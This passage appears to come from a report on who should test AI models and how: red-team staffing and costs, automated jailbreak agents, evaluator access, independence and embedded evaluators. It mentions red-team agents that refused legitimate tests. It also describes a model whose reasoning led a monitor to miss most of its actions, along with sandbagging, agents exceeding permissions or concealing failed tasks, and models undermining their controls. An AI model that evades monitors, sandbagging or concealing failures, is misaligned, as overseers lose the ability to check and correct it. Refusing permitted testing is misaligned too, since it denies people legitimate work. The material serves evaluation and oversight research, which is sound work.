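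Both checks depend on detecting misconduct in real use. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A developer relying on the first result might have concluded that its tests had predicted real behaviour very well. At least some monitors therefore have to assess actions without seeing the model's reasoning.

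Nobody can wait for enough cases of the most serious harms to check whether tests predict them. Developers can check whether their tests predict milder, related harms, such as agents exceeding their permissions or concealing a failed task. Success with these would not prove that the tests also work for a deliberate attack, which a model might hide more carefully. But if a test can't predict how often an agent exceeds its permissions in routine work, developers have no good reason to trust it to predict more serious harms.

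## Who should do the testing, and with what time and access

One engineer can run a benchmark overnight, but an interactive test needs people who know what to ask, people who can judge the answers, and people who make sure the model does no damage during the test. Developers employ many of these people. Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model, and often get it for only a few days.

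### The jobs

Subject experts can recognise harmful answers that other testers might miss. A reader without medical training might give full marks to a friendly reply that recommends a low dose of ibuprofen to the woman with weakened kidneys who takes lisinopril, while a pharmacist would object at once. OpenAI warned in 2024 that people would need more and more knowledge to judge outputs correctly as models improved. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the nonprofit's specialists in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics questioned that model by hand. It had already outscored every human expert on SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks, but the specialists found that it still lacked judgement and perspective and needed human input.

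Knowing a subject doesn't make somebody good at questioning a model. A virologist might ask for something dangerous, get a refusal and move on, while an experienced red-teamer would notice that the refusal contained part of the answer. Few people have both skills, so organisers may need to pair a specialist with a questioner, which doubles the staff hours.

Tests in other languages need fluent speakers. If somebody translates English prompts into Welsh, they test only how the model handles translated English. A Welsh speaker can add slang, local customs and the mix of Welsh and English that people use in text messages. Spreading the work over many languages also leaves little evidence about each. If 1,000 conversations are split evenly among 20 languages, each language gets 50, and finding no failures in 50 conversations is consistent with a failure rate as high as nearly 6%.

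Measurement specialists decide how many conversations the test needs, who should hold them and what conclusions the results can support. CSET (2025), reporting on a workshop about AI testing, points out that a developer's guesses about likely harms determine who joins the red team and which scenarios it tries. As a result, the team may not resemble ordinary users or skilled attackers. A measurement specialist can at least make sure that the published result isn't presented as covering both groups.

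Engineers build the test environment, contain the model and watch the runs. After models reached real systems during hacking exercises, a commentary in SC Media proposed that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, listing the version of the environment, its network access, the permitted targets and the safeguards in force. It also proposed that contracts require evaluators to tell past customers when an environment used in their tests turns out to be faulty, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. Without such records, a customer may not be able to tell whether its own runs were affected.

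Finally, somebody has to read transcripts, including those that a judge model has passed. A small organisation has to recruit for most of these jobs at once. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025 and added people in virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy.

### A budget for 1,000 conversations

Suppose a developer wants 1,000 half-hour conversations to find out whether a chatbot encourages lonely users to depend on it. The following rates are invented. Testers and reviewers cost £50 an hour, and two people spend ten minutes each on every transcript they review. A conversation has 20 turns, each adding 600 tokens. Models cost £4 per million tokens read and £20 per million written. In the automated version, an auditor model plays the user, a judge model scores every transcript, and people review 5% of them.

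| | People hold the conversations | An auditor model holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, criteria and pilot | 60 hours | 60 hours |
| Engineering and monitoring | 40 hours | 80 hours |
| Conversation | 500 hours | None |
| Reading by people | 333 hours (1,000 transcripts) | 17 hours (50 transcripts) |
| Total human time | 933 hours | 157 hours |
| Cost of running models | £650 | £1,200 |
| Total cost | About £47,300 | About £9,100 |

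Automation cuts the cost by about four-fifths. Running the models is cheap, even though the auditor and the target both process the whole transcript again at every turn. Long hidden reasoning could make the model costs ten times higher, but the automated version would still cost less than half as much as the human version.

The cost gap between human testers and an auditor model widens as the test grows, because the preparation and engineering are already paid for. Each further conversation costs about £42 with a human tester and £2 with an auditor model. Human testers would therefore have to find about 20 times as many new faults per conversation to be worth the extra money. They might do so if the auditor model keeps finding the same fault.

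The 5% review is the weak point of the automated version. If the judge model missed failures in 20 of the 1,000 transcripts, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about 35% of the time. If reviewers find no missed failures in the sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of transcripts with one is still nearly 6%. Lowering that bound to 1% means reading about 300 transcripts, which takes 100 hours and raises the total to about £13,200, still far below the cost of the human version. Reviewers should also read every transcript in which the judge reports a serious failure, since false alarms can waste a developer's time.

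The human version takes longer and costs more. If a tester can hold five hours of conversation a day and needs the rest for notes and breaks, 500 hours would take one person 100 working days. Five testers would need 20 days. To finish in four days, the developer would have to find 25 testers.

### People compared with machines

OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the main weakness of automated red teaming was that programs could produce large numbers of attacks but tended either to repeat known strategies or to invent new ones that didn't work. To address this, its researchers trained an attacker model with a reward for differing from its own past attempts as well as for succeeding.

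A later system lets one person direct a large amount of testing. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes the system, an agent from the security firm Dreadnode. An operator stated goals in ordinary language, and the agent chose the attacks, ran them and scored the results. In about three hours it made 674 attacks on Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, and reported success in 85% of them.

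The target was a mid-sized model from April 2025, so the success rate is weak evidence about current commercial systems. Kimi 2.5 served as both attacker and judge. Dreadnode acknowledges that a full assessment would take days rather than hours. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of the developers, told Help Net Security that nobody had formally compared the agent with expert testers. He expected skilled people to remain better at long chains of reasoning, manipulation that depends on context, and kinds of attack with few past examples. Some agents refused to help with legitimate tests because their underlying models classified the operator's goal as harmful.

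Automated attacks can also produce findings faster than people can check them. Help Net Security warns that a dashboard with 232 critical findings can give a false impression of security. If a person needed ten minutes to check each one, three hours of automated attacks would create nearly 39 hours of checking. Somebody would then have to decide which findings were real, which mattered in the product, and which the developer could accept.

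Some studies have measured how testers and methods compare, but none fully separates the effect of the tester's ability from that of the method. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), Mulla, Dawson and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges run by Dreadnode. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Successful manual attempts were often about five times as fast, particularly on some problems that called for creative reasoning. But only about 5% of users automated their attacks, and because they chose to do so, they may have been better at the challenges anyway. The firm that ran the study also sells automated testing.

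Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that human attackers who used several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had kept the success rate of automated, single-turn attacks below 10%. The humans had more turns as well as more ingenuity, so the comparison can't show which advantage mattered. Automated attackers that hold conversations have also improved since then.

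In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft recommend automation to cover more risks, and Microsoft offers its own free program for this, PyRIT. They still consider people essential for three tasks: specialists to assess medical or weapons-related content, people who know a culture to judge what is offensive in it, and people with emotional sensitivity to assess how a chatbot treats a user in distress. These conclusions come from an experienced team's own work, but the team did not run the same tests without people to see what it would miss.

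Bullwinkel and colleagues also advise testers to begin with what a product can do and where people will use it, because the same model poses different risks in a writing tool and a medical service. They add that testers often don't need access to gradients, since attackers in practice tend to use simpler techniques, and they distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarks, which can't cover harms that nobody has yet described.

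Gray Swan, an AI security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, sells both kinds of work. Gray Swan (2026) reports that its Arena, a platform for attack competitions, has more than 23,000 red-teamers. The company uses their findings to identify new techniques and develop benchmarks, and also sells automated attacks and monitoring. On 1 December 2026, it opened a public tracker of test results on 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with the chip company NVIDIA.

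The size of the pool doesn't show how many people are active, which languages they speak or whether any are doctors. A competition also attracts people who enjoy breaking models, and they may not notice when a chatbot gives a grieving user bad advice. But a large pool helps with the problem OpenAI described, since thousands of people are likely to try things that a single attacker model would not.

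Buyers who want to do the testing themselves can choose from several tools. OpenAI's *Red teaming* offers the company's own service and directs people who want open-source software to Promptfoo. Among the sellers, Dheekonda accepts that experts are better at unfamiliar attacks, and Microsoft, which has an experienced human team, accepts that people alone can't cover enough ground. It therefore makes sense to have people explore new products and judge difficult answers, and to use machines to repeat and vary what people have found.

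### The strain on testers

Some testers routinely elicit material that most people would avoid. To find out whether a chatbot will help a man control his girlfriend, for example, a tester has to write the man's messages convincingly, and succeeds only when the model gives harmful advice. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse and colleagues (2025) argue that this "interactional labor" can damage testers' mental health, and they treat this as a workplace safety problem.

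Pendse and colleagues compare red-teamers with actors, mental health professionals, conflict photographers and content moderators. Unlike moderators, who see harmful material that other people made, red-teamers help to make it. Actors, like red-teamers, speak as violent or abusive people, and some have routines for leaving a role at the end of a performance. Therapists can discuss difficult cases with a supervisor. The researchers use such practices to suggest what individual testers and their employers could do. These parallels give good reasons for concern but don't establish how many red-teamers suffer harm or which protections work best.

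Bullwinkel and colleagues recognise the same risk and want testers to have psychological support and be able to stop when they need to. Both measures affect the budget. If testers role-played abuse for only two hours a day, the 500 hours would take 250 working days instead of 100. An employer that kept to the original timetable would leave testers to bear part of the strain.

An auditor model can write the abuser's messages so that testers don't have to play that role, but they still have to read some of the results. The 5% of transcripts they review may contain a higher proportion of disturbing material, particularly if the judge model selects the worst ones. Employers can rotate the readers, let them hide images or passages they don't need, and tell applicants in advance what the work involves. A study that followed testers over several months, with a comparison group in other security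 work, would show whether these precautions are enough.

### Affected people

Experts may also disagree with the people affected about what counts as harm. If a housing office offers tenants a chatbot, a security tester might try to extract other tenants' records, and a lawyer might check its advice on eviction. A tenant who has been evicted could point out that if she had followed the chatbot's polite suggestion to wait for a letter, she would have missed the only week in which she could appeal.

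Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, make a broader case for involving the public. They interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. At such events, the public can report faults in a finished system but has no say in whether the developer should have built it or what it should do. Singh and colleagues want red teams to examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it, in addition to the model's replies. Older kinds of red teaming, in military and security work, already have this wider scope.

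They also ask who benefits from public events. Participants benefit by learning how models fail, but a company may also be getting free labour. They think people harmed by AI should be able to influence its development early, as well as seek redress afterwards.

Their case is mostly about who should have power. They support it with interviews and observation, which don't show how many more faults a public event would find than a professional team. Volunteers at a public event are also not a random sample of users, and Feffer and colleagues found that short sessions can push people towards the harms that are easiest to find. A housing office would learn more by paying 20 tenants to help write the criteria and then try the chatbot over several weeks. CSET likewise suggests supplementing red teaming with limited releases to small groups, whose ordinary use can show testers what to look for.

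### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

Developers know their models best and can test them at every stage, but they have a commercial interest in the result. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, who objects that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, accepts that outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, provide independent methods and add expertise, but recommends them only "where appropriate".

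Independent evaluators have begun to set minimum conditions for their own work. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announces that a group of them launched the forum and a new voluntary standard, AEF-1, which includes questions about the conditions of an evaluation and possible conflicts of interest. NPR reported that SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, noted in its disclosure for GPT-6 Astra that an independent evaluation under the standard often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI had agreed to five. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ultimately had four days to complete it.

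Four days may be enough to run existing benchmarks. A short deadline limits interactive testing more, because testers have to read the results of one round before designing the next. If a round of testing, reading and redesign takes two days, an evaluator can complete ten rounds in 20 days but only two in four. Hiring more testers would produce more conversations in each round but wouldn't add rounds. Testers also spend some of the time connecting to an unfamiliar system and finding out whether an odd result comes from the model or a bug in the test.

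The Astra case was not unusual. SecureBio had access to versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which included six weekdays (SecureBio, 2026). Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. He expects the problem to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power. An evaluator can protest a four-day window in a footnote, but it can't easily insist on 20 days, because it may get no access at all if it refuses.

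### What outsiders can see

With the right access, even a short test can show testers things that ordinary users can't see. For SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI switched off its biological filters and supplied a version not trained to refuse requests. In one test of whether a model could get round safety screening, the release candidate refused, but the version without refusals got the highest score SecureBio had recorded. A tester with only the public product would have learned that the safeguards worked on this task, but not how capable the model was without them.

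Other evaluators have had less access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, cites the nonprofit METR's evaluation of OpenAI's 2025 model o3. METR reported that its tests were "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had limited access to information about the model. An evaluator that can see only final answers has few ways to tell whether a model that does badly lacks the ability or is hiding it.

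In its statement of how it applies AEF-1, SecureBio says that for every assessment it requests a model as close as possible to the planned release, with the same tools and safeguards, and a separate version without safeguards. It chooses its own methods, writes its own conclusions and reports which versions it had access to and for how long. Developers may see the report before publication and ask for the removal of confidential business information, but may not remove unfavourable findings.

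SecureBio also protects its tests. It keeps some tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the tasks it shares. It gives developers only summary results, so they can't train a model to answer particular questions. Readers have to take the private tasks on trust, as they do with AILuminate's private prompts.

Testers who get more access can end up publishing less of what they find. In late 2026 METR studied from the inside how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public version omitted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep them secret. Readers had to accept the conclusions without seeing part of the evidence, much as they do with a developer's own system card,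 although in this case an outside organisation had seen that evidence.

### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to keep up "a cordial relationship with AI companies". The disclosure helps readers judge METR's work, but the incentive remains because METR could still lose access to the next model if it published a harsh report.

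SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs and sometimes charges nothing, but it refuses any payment that depends on the results. Gray Swan does private evaluations for AI companies but pays for its public ones itself, and it says it keeps full editorial control over them. This is better than letting companies sponsor their own public scores. But the companies in Gray Swan's public tracker may also be its customers or hope for favourable results, and a published conflict-of-interest policy can reduce the resulting pressure but not remove it.

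Paying evaluators from a common fund would weaken their financial ties to the companies they assess. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that all the leading developers contribute to such a fund and that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money. Since the developers founded the Forum, someone else would have to choose the evaluators for the plan to work. Governments can also commission work directly. SecureBio belongs to a consortium, led by FAR.AI, that will develop and run tests for three years for the European Commission, a regulator that doesn't sell models.

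*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* lists nine criteria for deciding whether governments, their contractors, grant-funded outsiders or AI companies should develop a particular evaluation. It also recommends accreditation and brokers between evaluators and companies. Different organisations could then develop different evaluations. For example, a government might develop tests that use secret information about weapons, while a company could develop routine tests of its own product's tone, provided outsiders check some of the results.

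### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Six days later, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises evaluators access comparable to an employee's. They will be able to watch a model develop during training, speak to staff, follow release decisions and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

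Such access could solve the problem of the four-day window. Evaluators who are already inside can prepare tests before a model is ready and study versions the public never sees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a final check shortly before release comes too late for some of the worst risks, because developers use models internally long before then. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, began during internal work on unreleased models. Apollo Research does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing of that attack supports its point.

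NPR found a conflict of interest in the Accenture agreement. Another part of Anthropic already works with Accenture to promote business use of Anthropic's products. If Accenture's evaluators delayed a major release, they might hurt a line of business from which their employer expects to profit. Accenture referred NPR to the two companies' press releases, neither of which mentions the conflict, and Anthropic did not reply.

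Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic said that in the long term the money should come from a pool or from governments. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter with three minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. No AI developer should own or govern the evaluators, they should have no other significant business with a developer, and their pay should not depend on their findings. On NPR's account, Accenture appears to fail the second condition.

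Even if Accenture's findings are right, its conflict of interest means that a clean report will persuade fewer people. This matters because Anthropic wants the arrangement to make its accountability easier to verify. More than one evaluator would help. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the agreement is not exclusive and that Anthropic planned to name other evaluators. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funds. But critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence too, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

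OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the terms of its agreement. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. The team will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

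Four months is more than 80 working days, about 20 times what SecureBio had for Astra. Apollo Research is also allowed to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work. Otherwise, readers could assume that a subject it didn't mention had been tested and raised no concerns. If OpenAI refused to show the evaluators certain training records, for example, they could still report that they hadn't seen them.

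In September Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing requires the same access as an employee, but in November it accepted access under narrower rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the agreements fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised two months earlier. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed on 29 September. The accord mentions an independent external evaluator, so the pilot may well satisfy it even if it falls short of Altman's pledge.

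Unlike visiting evaluators, those who share an office with a development team for months may come to see its decisions as reasonable, and some may hope for a job there. Resident supervisors at banks have posed a similar problem. Fixed terms, rotation and a waiting period before an evaluator can join the company would reduce the risk, though some knowledge would be lost. None of these precautions would help much if the company could end the arrangement after an awkward report.

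### What the EU's Code asks for

The most detailed official expectations are in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Act classes as having "systemic risk". The code commits only developers that sign it. Most large American developers signed, though Meta declined and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Act still requires developers that don't sign to evaluate their models, but they can show in other ways that they have done so.

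| Subject | What signatories commit to |
|---|---|
| Qualifications | Evaluation teams combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. A doctorate, equivalent research or three years of relevant work are among the indications. |
| Time and resources | Teams have adequate time to design, debug, run and analyse tests, with adequate staff and computing power. |
| Access | Teams have adequate access to the model and information about it. After release, outside evaluators also get adequate free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. |
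| Independence | Qualified outside evaluators test the model as well as the developer's own staff, with exceptions. |

A signatory can do without outside evaluation if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for evaluators and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Some subjects have so few specialists that this exception could apply fairly often.

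The Code doesn't settle what appropriate access means in practice. A developer might consider a version without filters adequate, while an evaluator might want to see the model's internal activity. The qualifications the Code requires also don't guarantee that somebody can question a chatbot well. Somebody could work with viruses for three years without learning how, and a teenager who wins attack competitions might be excellent at it with no qualifications. A mixed team could satisfy the Code and have both subject knowledge and skill at questioning.

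NPR reports that the AI Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them, so the commitment to use them comes from the Code of Practice. Signatories' safety reports should include external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Regulators can therefore see whether outsiders tested a model, even when the public version of a report omits the details.

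The Commission can also evaluate a model itself. The Future of Life Institute welcomed draft rules that would let the Commission inspect the state of a system and get every level of access that a developer gives its own employees. Unlike SecureBio, a regulator with that power doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. It still needs people who can carry out the evaluations, which is one reason for the contract with FAR.AI's consortium.

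### Measuring how much human testing is needed

The existing comparisons of people and machines don't show how a developer should divide a fixed budget between them. In the example above, £47,300 pays for either 1,000 human conversations or nearly 20,000 automated ones with 5% reviewed. A fair trial would give each side the same money and count the distinct faults it found, so 500 versions of one jailbreak would count once. Judges would check each fault and rate its severity without knowing which side had found it.

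The overlap between the two sides would also help to estimate how many faults both had missed. Suppose people find 40 faults, machines find 60, and 30 of these are the same. Ecologists who catch and mark animals use the formula

estimated total = (found by people × found by machines) / found by both

which gives 40 × 60 / 30 = 80. The two sides have found 70 different faults, so about ten remain. The formula assumes that a fault that one side finds is no more likely than any other to turn up on the other side. In practice, both sides would find the obvious faults, so the true number remaining is probably higher.

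The ten faults that only people found would matter most to the developer. If those faults were minor, the developer could move most of its testers to reading transcripts and designing new tests. If one of them was the chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, the developer would need to keep people testing through conversation, at least on that subject. Developers would have to repeat the trial with new auditor models, since the number of faults that only people can find may shrink, and may do so more slowly in some subjects or languages.

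Evidence about time would be easier to collect. Evaluators with 20 days or more could record the day on which they first noticed each serious fault. If they noticed nearly all of them in the first four days, SecureBio's short window would be less of a concern. If they noticed half after the tenth day, a regulator would have good reason to require a longer window. Embedded evaluators could start keeping this record now, and Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI would be long enough to produce a useful one.
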